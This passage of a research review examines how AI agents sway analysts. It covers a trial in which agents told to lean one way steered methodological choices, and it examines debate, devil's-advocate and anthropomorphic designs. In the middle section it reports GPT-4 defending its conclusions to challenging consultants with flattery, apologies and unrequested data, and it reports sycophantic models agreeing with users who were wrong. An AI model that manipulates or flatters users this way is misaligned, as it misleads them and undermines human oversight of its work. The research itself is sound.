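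If no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, the agent's lean determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever way the agent leaned. Because a coin flip set the lean, half of those choices (14% of all decisions) matched it by chance. Together, the 72% and 14% make up the 86% of decisions that matched the lean.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four measures in advance. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the agent's lean made no difference.

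| Measure | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Making the final recommendation the agent favoured | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The second row covers analysts who had already stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent then argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The coin also determined whether the agent agreed, so the 6% shows how often analysts changed their minds for other reasons.

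These figures also suggest that the agent had more influence when the analyst had not yet stated a preference. If the agent agreed with stated preferences about half the time, as a coin flip implies, analysts who had stated one ended up with the agent's option in about 77% of cases (the average of 60% and 94%). Since the overall figure was 86%, the figure for analysts who had not stated a preference must have been higher than 86%. This does not prove that stating a preference protects analysts from the agent's influence, because they may have done so mainly on choices they already knew well.

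### The effect on the recommendation

Which option the agent favoured had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. Each group had roughly 25 analysts, so one analyst's choice changes the group's percentage by about four points.

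The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports that the p-value of 0.069 comes from the main model, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics, and is above the conventional limit of 0.05. Without that adjustment, the p-value is 0.037. Both values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, putting both above the limit. The trial is too small to distinguish a moderate effect on the recommendation from no effect.

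Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the analysts having, at that stage, an estimate of the gain and a threshold to compare it with. But the agent had already influenced how the analysts produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance, the assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

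If that result holds with new analysts, most of the agent's influence on the recommendation came early, through choices that look technical. An analyst who resisted the agent's final advice and relied on the numbers would still be relying on numbers that the coin flips had changed. To judge how much an AI has shaped a report, a supervisor would need to check the choice of measure and method as well as the conclusion.

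### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

None of this is overreliance, because both options were defensible and the advice was not wrong. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up intellectual autonomy. That is hard to dispute for any single analyst, since someone with no strong view who hears a good case for one method has a reason to use it.

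In most of the trial's decisions, the analyst would have accepted the opposite case if the coin had landed the other way. Analysts used their expertise to reject bad methods, but the coin flip usually determined which good method they chose. People who read the report, however, will assume that the analyst weighed the alternatives and used expertise to choose between them.

Arbitrary influences also affect analysts who work without AI. They may choose a method because a teacher preferred it or because their software makes it easy. But these influences vary between analysts, whereas many analysts may use the same model. Suppose ten teams study the same question and each can choose between two defensible methods. If they choose independently with even odds, the chance that all ten pick the same method is about 0.2%. If all ten use AI agents that favour the same method, and each team follows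 that preference 86% of the time, the chance is about 22%. A minister who received ten matching reports might mistake them for ten independent judgements.

Herdağdelen and colleagues worry about this in science and public policy, and also in AI safety research, where agents already run experiments and analyse the results. Human experts are supposed to check that work independently, which they can't do if they take their methods and interpretations from the agents.

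The strength of the effect in ordinary work is unknown. The researchers strengthened the AI's lean toward one answer so that they could measure its influence, and the trial covered only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. An everyday assistant may argue less firmly, or mention the alternative without being asked.

Agents do favour some analytical choices over others, though. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked an AI agent to estimate average effects from survey data. The agent reported effects for individuals on every run in the programming language R, but effects for the population in Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language, which have nothing to do with the research question. In a separate reanalysis using difference-in-differences, modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's own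 analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but the agent did not reach that conclusion on any run.

The trial also can't show whether analysts do better with an agent than without one. Another 11 analysts, who chose to work without AI, took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 with an agent. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50. But the group without AI was self-selected and had less experience on average, so the difference may have little to do with the agent. The trial randomised analysts only between agents with opposite leans. It shows that the lean mattered, but not how the same analysts would have chosen with a neutral agent, or with a human colleague who made the same case.

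### Borrowed reasons

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Analysts' reuse of the agent's arguments is partly harmless. People asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they got them, and a sound argument is still sound if it came from a machine. Some overlap would also occur anyway, because an analyst who chose difference-in-differences unaided would probably give the same textbook argument for it as the agent. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain this way.

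A more serious problem is that the analysts' sense of ownership did not reflect how much the agent had influenced them. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced analysts who considered the recommendation their own about as much as it influenced those who gave the agent the leading role. Mediafax adds that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. A supervisor therefore can't tell how much an agent shaped a report by asking whether the analyst feels responsible for it or believes it.

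The researchers suggest that experts often start without a finished position and form one as they work. If they hear a persuasive case for only one option, they may take over its assumptions without giving the alternative much thought. They then have no earlier opinion to compare the resulting view with.

Experience may make such influence harder to admit. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years in the job, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The undergraduates admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

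Intelligence analysts have a duty to assess plausible alternatives, and adopting an AI agent's reasons could weaken that safeguard. If an analyst learned about the alternatives from an agent that favoured one of them, the analyst's report may look balanced but repeat the agent's reasons for dismissing the rest.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

The agents in Anthropic's trial were instructed to give way to contrary evidence. An assistant without such instructions may defend its answer when a user questions it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports a study of this behaviour by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and the model's replies, and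 classified the persuasive tactics in those replies.

When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analyses the consultants had not requested. If they pressed further, the model apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it combined more kinds of appeal by presenting itself as credible, reinforcing its logic and building rapport.

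Kellogg and colleagues sorted the tactics into the three classical types of rhetoric. Appeals to credibility included step-by-step calculations and apologies that treated errors as minor. One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by a suggestion that the consultant had failed to supply the financial data. Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that supported the first answer. Appeals to emotion included echoing the consultant's words and using "we", as if the model and the consultant were partners.

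GPT-4 could describe a consultant's objection as correct and still recommend the same brand, which differs from simple sycophancy. An analyst who takes the polite opening for a concession may believe that the model has revised its analysis when only its tone has changed.

The published accounts differ on the sample size. Walsh reports 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants. The figures could both be correct if the 72 were among the 244.

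Walsh reports what GPT-4 wrote, but not how many consultants changed their recommendation because of it or how they would have reacted to the same information in a neutral tone. Randazzo suggests that people accept the output because they are either persuaded or worn down, but the model's replies alone can't show whether either happened. Models released since 2023 may also respond differently to challenges.

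Persuasion is also hard to distinguish from a proper answer. A consultant who asks for justification is asking for more supporting evidence, and a good adviser who is right should hold firm. The behaviour is harmful if the model defends its wrong conclusions as strongly as its right ones, because users then cannot tell them apart by challenging the model.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, defends 90% of its conclusions whether they are right or wrong. A conclusion it defends is still 80% likely to be right. If the model instead defended 90% of its right conclusions and 30% of its wrong ones, a conclusion it defended would be right about 92% of the time (0.72 / 0.78). A study that recorded how often a model defends right and wrong conclusions would show whether questioning it is a useful check. Without those rates, an analyst has good reason to look for evidence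 outside the conversation.

Herdağdelen and colleagues measured how much an agent's arguments changed analysts' choices, but they had told the agent to argue. Kellogg and colleagues saw a model argue without being told to, but their tally of its tactics doesn't show how much it changed anyone's choice. It is still unknown how much an ordinary assistant's unprompted arguments sway working analysts.

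### Persuasion, anchoring or saved effort?

Analysts might adopt an agent's option because its arguments convince them, because it is the first option they consider seriously, or because agreeing saves them the work of thinking through the alternative. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or merely went along.

Language models can persuade people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people had short, multi-round debates with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as demographics. GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. But these were general participants in set debates, with no analysis to complete. The best evidence for persuasion in the Anthropic trial is that analysts gave up a stated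 preference in 60% of cases when the agent opposed it.

Those switches are hard to explain by anchoring, because an analyst's stated preference was the anchor and they should have stayed close to it. Anchoring could still explain some of the choices where the analyst had no view until the agent offered one. The estate agents show that a starting figure can influence professionals without any argument, although choosing between two methods isn't quite like estimating a price, which can move by degrees.

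Saved effort is plausible because people often use AI to avoid thinking. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* describes a randomised trial of 52 mostly junior software developers using an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a later test of the concepts, and those without one scored about 65%. Developers who delegated everything to the AI took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result took about 24 minutes and scored 86%. The developers chose their own ways of working, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were more curious to begin with.

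In the farm analysis, the effort saved would have been mental. Claude Code could write the program for either option, and the analyst could ask for the other one in a sentence. To work out whether the other option was better, the analyst had to think about land, costs and why farms had joined.

If people defer to AI mainly to save effort, rewarding good decisions should make them defer less. The evidence is mixed. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more. TecnoAndroid reports a different result in a study that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro released in July 2026. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, far fewer admitted ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level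 without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the influence of the suggestions only slightly. The tasks may explain the difference, since a motivated person can trace a route through a maze but may have no way to check the answer to a hard factual question.

New versions of the farm trial could separate the mechanisms, because each mechanism predicts a different pattern.

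| Change to the trial | If persuasion dominates | If anchoring dominates | If saved effort dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent names its option but gives no reasons | Deference falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Analysts study both options before the agent names one | Little change | Deference falls | Deference falls, as they have already done the thinking |
| Analysts earn a bonus if their choice survives questioning by an expert | Little change | Little change | Deference falls |
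| Analysts repeat the task a week later without the agent | They keep the agent's option and can defend it | They drift back towards their usual method | They drift back towards their usual method |

Removing the agents' arguments would be the simplest of these changes and perhaps the most informative. Every agent in the original trial both recommended an option and argued for it, so we don't know how much of the 72-point effect came from the arguments. If a recommendation alone had almost the same effect, making the arguments more balanced would do little to reduce deference.

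Asking the analysts why they agreed would not show whether the agent's arguments convinced them or they followed it to save effort, because they can repeat those arguments equally fluently in either case.

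## Can an AI correct an analyst's bias by presenting opposing arguments?

If analysts tend to adopt whichever defensible option an AI agent argues for, one remedy is to have it argue the other side too. Organisations already use devil's advocates, people who argue against the prevailing view whatever they privately think. A language model could do the same for every draft at little cost, but someone would have to design it to do so, because assistants tend to agree with their users.

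### Assistants that agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured this tendency in 11 language models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

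Agreement from such a model is weak evidence. Suppose it also agrees with 90% of users who are right. A user who starts with a 50% chance of being right should then raise that estimate to only about 64% when the model agrees (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51)). If the model agreed with only 10% of users who are wrong, its agreement would justify raising the estimate to 90%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments to see how people react to sycophancy. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which the forum had judged the user wrong, followed by a reply that either affirmed the user or took the forum's side. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Participants in both experiments rated the results on seven-point scales.

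| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Read a reply | Discussed own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore reinforce sycophancy. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which would be a serious omission in an assessment of a foreign government.

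These experiments were about quarrels between people, though, and people may not want to be told they are right as much when the question is about intelligence analysis. The experiments also compared two kinds of AI reply, so part of the difference may be because the critical replies made people less sure of themselves.

An analyst's question can itself introduce bias. Asking "Why did this group attack us?" instead of "Who attacked us?" assumes that the group was responsible. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models' answers varies greatly with the slant of the prompt. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, argues in *Intelligence After Next* that AI is good at finding more examples of what analysts already know, such as heavy equipment in satellite images, but does little to help them find contradictory evidence. It proposes search systems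 that look for both.

### A critic that comments on a draft

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced a programme of this kind in January 2023, called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) illustrates the need for it with the case of Curveball, the codename of a fabricator who supplied virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. The intelligence agencies discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence of the fabrications.

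With REASON, the analyst would write a draft as usual, and the software would comment on it. Some comments would point to relevant evidence the analyst had not considered, including evidence against the draft's conclusion. Others would identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning or help the analyst see which explanation had the most support. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA*, the call for proposals defines weak reasoning as reasoning that fails to substantiate a judgement or contains logical flaws. If a draft blamed a blackout on sabotage, one comment might point to a maintenance report the analyst had not read, and another might point out that an intercepted call fits an accident equally well.

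The analyst would then decide what to change. The programme's official page, IARPA's *REASON*, compares the software to a grammar checker and stresses that it should not write reports or add to analysts' workload. Structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses do add to that workload, because they involve extra steps.

IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the technology and to have an independent team test whether it led to better reports. No test results appear to be public. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the programme could still be running in late 2026, and the lack of results does not suggest that it failed. The main question, whether analysts would act on the good comments and dismiss the bad ones, remains open.

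### Opponents and debaters

When an AI system plays devil's advocate, the analyst first states a judgement, the system makes the best case it can for the opposite, and the analyst replies or revises. The system objects every time, unlike a critic, which can report that a draft's reasoning is strong.

In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers over several rounds, responding to each other, while a person reads along and decides which answer is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers also swapped which debater argued for which answer, to guard against the speaking order favoring one position.

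Debates can also involve more than two parties. In a multi-persona debate, the user enters a topic and the system invents characters with different professions and backgrounds, such as an economist and a teacher. The characters take turns giving arguments. The user can replace them, add new ones or ask for another round.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a less intrusive design called evaluative AI. The system may first filter out unlikely hypotheses or suggest new ones. The person then chooses which hypotheses to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each, perhaps in comparison with a rival. The person also draws the conclusion, usually without a recommendation from the system.

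Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose fuel convoys near a border are 60% likely if an attack is coming and 30% likely otherwise. The ratio is 2, so its logarithm is positive and the convoys count in favour of an attack. If soldiers going on leave are 10% likely before an attack and 40% likely otherwise, the ratio is 1/4, and the leave counts against an attack. The weights of independent pieces of evidence add, and their ratios multiply. If these two are independent, together they halve the odds of an attack (2 × 1/4 = 1/2). Evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero, which matches the rule in analysis of competing hypotheses.

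In experiments by Le and colleagues, people with this display made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received either a recommendation or only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. The result is promising, but the tasks had known answers and a model that could estimate the probabilities, whereas nobody has reliable figures for how often convoys appear before invasions.

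The design also depends on the person's curiosity. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tests a version that shows the evidence for and against an option only on request. An analyst who is sure of one hypothesis may never ask for the case against it.

*GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that applies a similar idea to documents. In one example, an intelligence analyst writes two competing five-year judgements and uses the tool to compare the claims and evidence behind them. Neither judgement is well supported, and the evidence does not favour one over the other. That is useful for a decision-maker to know, and an assistant that had to recommend one judgement could have hidden it. The tool's designers assessed it with worked scenarios and expert feedback, so its effect on the quality of judgements is unknown.

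### What people read and what they believe

Presenting opposing arguments can fail at several stages. The analyst may not read them, may read them without changing a belief, or may change a belief that was right. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tested the early stages with a multi-persona debate written by GPT-4.

Forty people, mostly recruited from a pool of university students, explored eight controversial topics, such as a universal basic income and the colonisation of space. Each person used the debate for four topics and, for the other four, a search engine that lists arguments for and against in two columns. Both systems offered opposing views, so the comparison shows only whether a debate adds anything to a plain list. One participant's eye-tracking data were unusable, which left 39.

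An eye tracker recorded how long and how often participants looked at each argument. Shi and colleagues corrected for the length of the text and calculated

opposing share = O / (O + S)

where O is the average attention to each persona who disagreed with the participant and S is the average attention to each who agreed. A value above 0.5 means that the participant gave a typical opponent more attention than a typical supporter. Participants also stated their position and their confidence in it before and after each topic. The belief change score multiplies the number of points they moved away from their original position, on a five-point scale, by their average confidence.

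| Measure | Two-column search | Persona debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing share, by reading time | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Opposing share, by number of looks | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Belief change, mean | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The p-values come from tests of whether the debate did better than the other system, so a value above 0.5 means that the difference favored the other system. The debate did not lead people to read more opposing material or change their beliefs more, and the median belief change was zero with both systems.

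The opposing share also makes the debate look more balanced than it was. Participants could choose their personas, and on average they chose almost one fewer who disagreed with them than who agreed. The formula hides this imbalance because it averages time over the personas on each side. Someone who chose three supporters and two opponents, with an opposing share of 0.52, would have spent only about 42% of the time on opposing arguments. Shi and colleagues also excluded trials in which participants looked at only one side. In the debate system, these participants had picked personas from only one side, so the figures leave out its most one-sided users.

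Participants who chose more opponents changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38), but they may have been more open-minded to begin with. In the two-column search, participants who read more of the opposing side also tended to change their beliefs more. This link was weaker in the debate, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Shi and colleagues emphasise one benefit of the debate, which they call a buffering effect. People who scored high on a questionnaire measuring the tendency to favour confirming information gave opposing arguments less attention, and the debate seemed to reduce that pattern by about three percentage points. The p-values were 0.085 for reading time and 0.150 for the number of looks, so chance could easily explain the reduction.

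Even a clear rise in belief change would not have shown that the debate improved anyone's judgement. Questions such as whether to colonise space have no agreed answer, and a student gains as many points for giving up a well-founded view as for giving up a prejudice.

### From changed beliefs to accuracy

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used questions with known answers. The claims about COVID-19 came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They recruited 68 judges online, 34 with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics.

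Each judge first marked a claim as true or false and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges then answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

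| | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so the clear evidence of a benefit comes from people whose general views already agreed with the science.

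The published figures for those mainstream judges also show that debate helped mainly by stopping an adviser from talking them out of right answers. They kept 87% of their right answers after a debate, but only 64% with a single adviser. They corrected nearly the same share of their wrong answers in both cases, about 43% after a debate and 42% with a single adviser.

The value of that protection depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Across all judges, final accuracy was about 84% when the single adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, judges would match the 70.1% accuracy they reached with debate when the adviser was right about 70% of the time, and would reach about 79% when it was right 90% of the time. Debate therefore makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or an organisation can't tell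 how often it is wrong, which is true of many intelligence questions but not of routine lookups.

Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after hearing a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than the baseline. In both conditions, overconfidence was worst among judges who were more than 80% sure.

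### The price of constant objection

Rahman and colleagues' experiment included something close to a devil's advocate, though it wasn't designed to test one. In 223 sessions, the single adviser happened to argue against the judge's first answer. Judges corrected 74.7% of their mistakes when the adviser was right, but kept 49.3% of their right answers when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

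This follows from the design. A devil's advocate is wrong whenever the analyst is right, so the better the analyst, the more often its arguments point the wrong way. If *p* is the share of first answers that are right,

final accuracy = *p* × right answers kept + (1 − *p*) × wrong answers corrected

At the rates above, an analyst whose initial answers are right 50% of the time would improve to 62%, while one who starts at 80% would fall to 54%. The break-even point is about 60%. These rates come from laypeople judging medical claims, and specialists would probably keep more of their right answers. An analyst who starts at 80% benefits from constant opposition only if they correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they abandon right ones.

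An analyst who knows that the system objects to every draft learns nothing about a draft from the fact that it objected. Only the content of the objection can help, for example by pointing to a report the analyst had missed, but an analyst who has learned to dismiss objections may dismiss that one too. If the system instead objects only to some drafts, and more often to bad ones than to good ones, whether it objects gives the analyst some evidence of a draft's quality.

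### Advice against common biases

An AI can also point out a bias directly, without defending any particular view. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three had access to "Pip", an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the question. One of these three groups could choose whether to consult Pip, while the "shown" and "reflective" groups had to consult it before answering. The reflective group's version of Pip encouraged participants to think and had instructions not to give answers.

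Each scenario had two versions that differed in a detail that should not affect the answer. One scenario tested the sunk cost fallacy, which is letting money already spent influence a decision about the future. Participants imagined they had paid either $300 or $30 in advance for a hotel meeting room, and then a library offered them a better room for free. Another tested outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver took the route with the lower risk of delay and either arrived on time or got stuck. Participants then chose a route for the next trip.

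| Bias | What the irrelevant detail changed | No AI | "Shown" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Share staying with the hotel | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Share switching to the riskier route | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Median estimate of daily births in the US | 24,000 | 2,000 |

The anchoring result may have little to do with better reasoning. Participants first saw a random starting number, either 100 or 50,000, and the right answer is about 9,900. If a model supplies roughly the right figure, the starting number becomes irrelevant. The model could not supply that figure for an unknown quantity, such as the number of warheads in a hidden store.

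A fourth scenario tested the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. People without AI did not show this effect when choosing a magazine subscription, but those in the "shown" group did. In BIT's own trials of the assistant, Pip correctly identified the decoy and explained that it pushes people towards the expensive subscription, but then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. A model that can name a bias may still give biased advice, and correctly naming the bias can make that advice more convincing.

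The reflective version did not significantly reduce the sunk cost effect, but it did make people's answers more consistent across two moral dilemmas about a runaway train. In these simple scenarios, a direct answer generally had a larger effect than an invitation to reflect. Questioning procedures that organisations require analysts to follow have further benefits and drawbacks to consider.

Dropout weakens all the comparisons. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 70% in the "shown" group and 65% in the reflective one, probably because people in the two AI groups had to wait for Pip's replies. Those who stayed may have been more patient and careful. BIT also gave everyone two new scenarios without AI, on sunk costs and decoys, and found no significant differences between the groups, so any correction from Pip appeared only while people were using it.

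### Judging other people's arguments

Psychology offers some support for the idea that opposing arguments should help. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, set out in 2011, holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to avoid being persuaded by bad arguments, rather than to find the truth alone. On this account, people producing arguments look for reasons to support a position they already hold, but they are more demanding when they assess somebody else's arguments, because accepting a bad one could harm them.

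On this view, confirmation bias is a normal feature of producing arguments, and telling analysts to "consider the alternatives" asks them to argue against their own position, which is what people do worst. If an AI supplies the case for the alternative, the analyst only has to evaluate it, which people do better. The theory also suggests why an assistant that agrees with the analyst is risky. It adds supporting reasons that the analyst has no motive to examine. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges corrected only 19% of their wrong answers when the single adviser defended those answers.

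But the experiment also shows the theory's limits, because a lone adviser arguing for a falsehood talked people out of half their right answers. That should not have happened if people were good at judging any opponent's argument. Judges did much better when a second debater attacked the false claim. Laypeople may be able to tell which of two arguments holds up better in a debate even if they can't find the flaw in either one alone. The theory is also based on human discussion, in which speakers who mislead others lose their trust. A language model can argue fluently for either side without facing that penalty.

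A balanced format can mislead when the evidence is lopsided, a problem known as false balance. Two debaters get equal space even when one has almost no evidence, and a list with one argument for a hypothesis and three against suggests that the case against is stronger, which may be wrong. Suppose the argument in favour makes the hypothesis 20 times as likely, relative to its rival, and each of the three others makes it 1.5 times less likely. Together they still favour the hypothesis by almost six to one (20 / 1.5³). A display that shows the weight of each argument avoids this problem, provided that the weights are about right.

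Opposing arguments might also harden views. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and both sides reported becoming more convinced of what they already believed. There is little sign of this backlash in the AI experiments. The average participant in Shi and colleagues' study moved slightly away from their original position with both systems. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the larger danger was giving in too easily. They write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges who faced an opposing adviser abandoned 51% of their correct answers.

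Judges who were confidently wrong were the hardest to correct. After a debate, judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence (40 or below), but only 33% of those they had held with strong confidence (above 70). With a single adviser instead of a debate, judges corrected 42% of the strongly held wrong answers, although the difference could be due to chance. Debate may do less to correct confident judges because one side always argues for their original answer, so an analyst who is confidently wrong hears new arguments for the mistake as well as against it.

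## Does a humanlike presentation change trust and reliance?

The AI advisers and debaters in those experiments presented their arguments as plain text. Many commercial assistants also have a name, a friendly manner or a voice. Humanlike presentation of this kind uses design cues that encourage people to treat a system as a person. Researchers call it anthropomorphism when people respond by attributing human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to the system.

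A photograph or a friendly greeting is the same whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help an analyst decide which answers to accept. It could still change how many answers the analyst accepts or checks.

### The cues

| Cue | What an analyst's assistant might have |
|---|---|
| Face or body | A photograph, an avatar or a robot's body |
| Voice | Spoken answers with natural pauses |
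| First-person language | "I think these are tanks" instead of "Probably tanks" |
| Warmth | Praise for the question, emojis, sympathy |
| Claimed reasoning or feeling | "I've thought hard about this" or "This report worries me" |
| Social role | The title of senior analyst, or the manner of a friend |

Experiments often change several humanlike cues at once, even though designers can vary each one separately. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (Sánchez Olszewski, 2024) describes two influential older experiments. In one, people who used a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice reported more trust in it than people who used the same car without them. In the other, people trusted a diabetes app more when it showed a picture of a doctor instead of a picture of gears. The car experiment can't show whether the voice mattered more than the name. The doctor's picture combined a face with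 a social role, and the role may explain most of the difference in trust.

### Perceived competence and perceived goodwill

Psychologists have long held that people judge one another on competence (how capable someone is) and warmth (whether they mean well). Humanlike cues could affect an analyst's reliance on an AI assistant through either judgment. Analysts who think the assistant is competent will expect its answers to be right. If they think it means well, they may stop looking for slanted or missing evidence, or feel awkward about contradicting it.

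PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, a report on research into financial advice, similarly distinguishes cognitive trust, which is a belief in an adviser's skill and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on emotion. Designers could correct an inflated view of the assistant's competence by showing analysts its past errors, but this might do little to reduce trust that comes from liking to work with it.

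Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, separately varied a chatbot's warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy. Their 115 participants, mostly students, talked to the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers instructed it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each quality. Half the participants talked to versions that combined different levels of warmth and competence, and the other half talked to versions that combined different levels of the two kinds of empathy. Participants then rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

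| Quality, raised from minimal to maximal | Perceived humanlikeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy (recognising what the user feels) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) | +0.5 | No significant effect |

Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth made a chatbot seem human, but competence increased people's trust in it far more. A design can therefore make a system seem humanlike while hardly changing how much people trust it. Participants may have been partly right to trust the competent chatbot more, because a chatbot instructed to seem incompetent may have given worse answers. The researchers collected only ratings and did not measure whether participants accepted wrong answers.

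### Humanlike chatbots in several countries

The largest of these experiments with live chatbots, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), found a similar split. In it, 3,500 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food.

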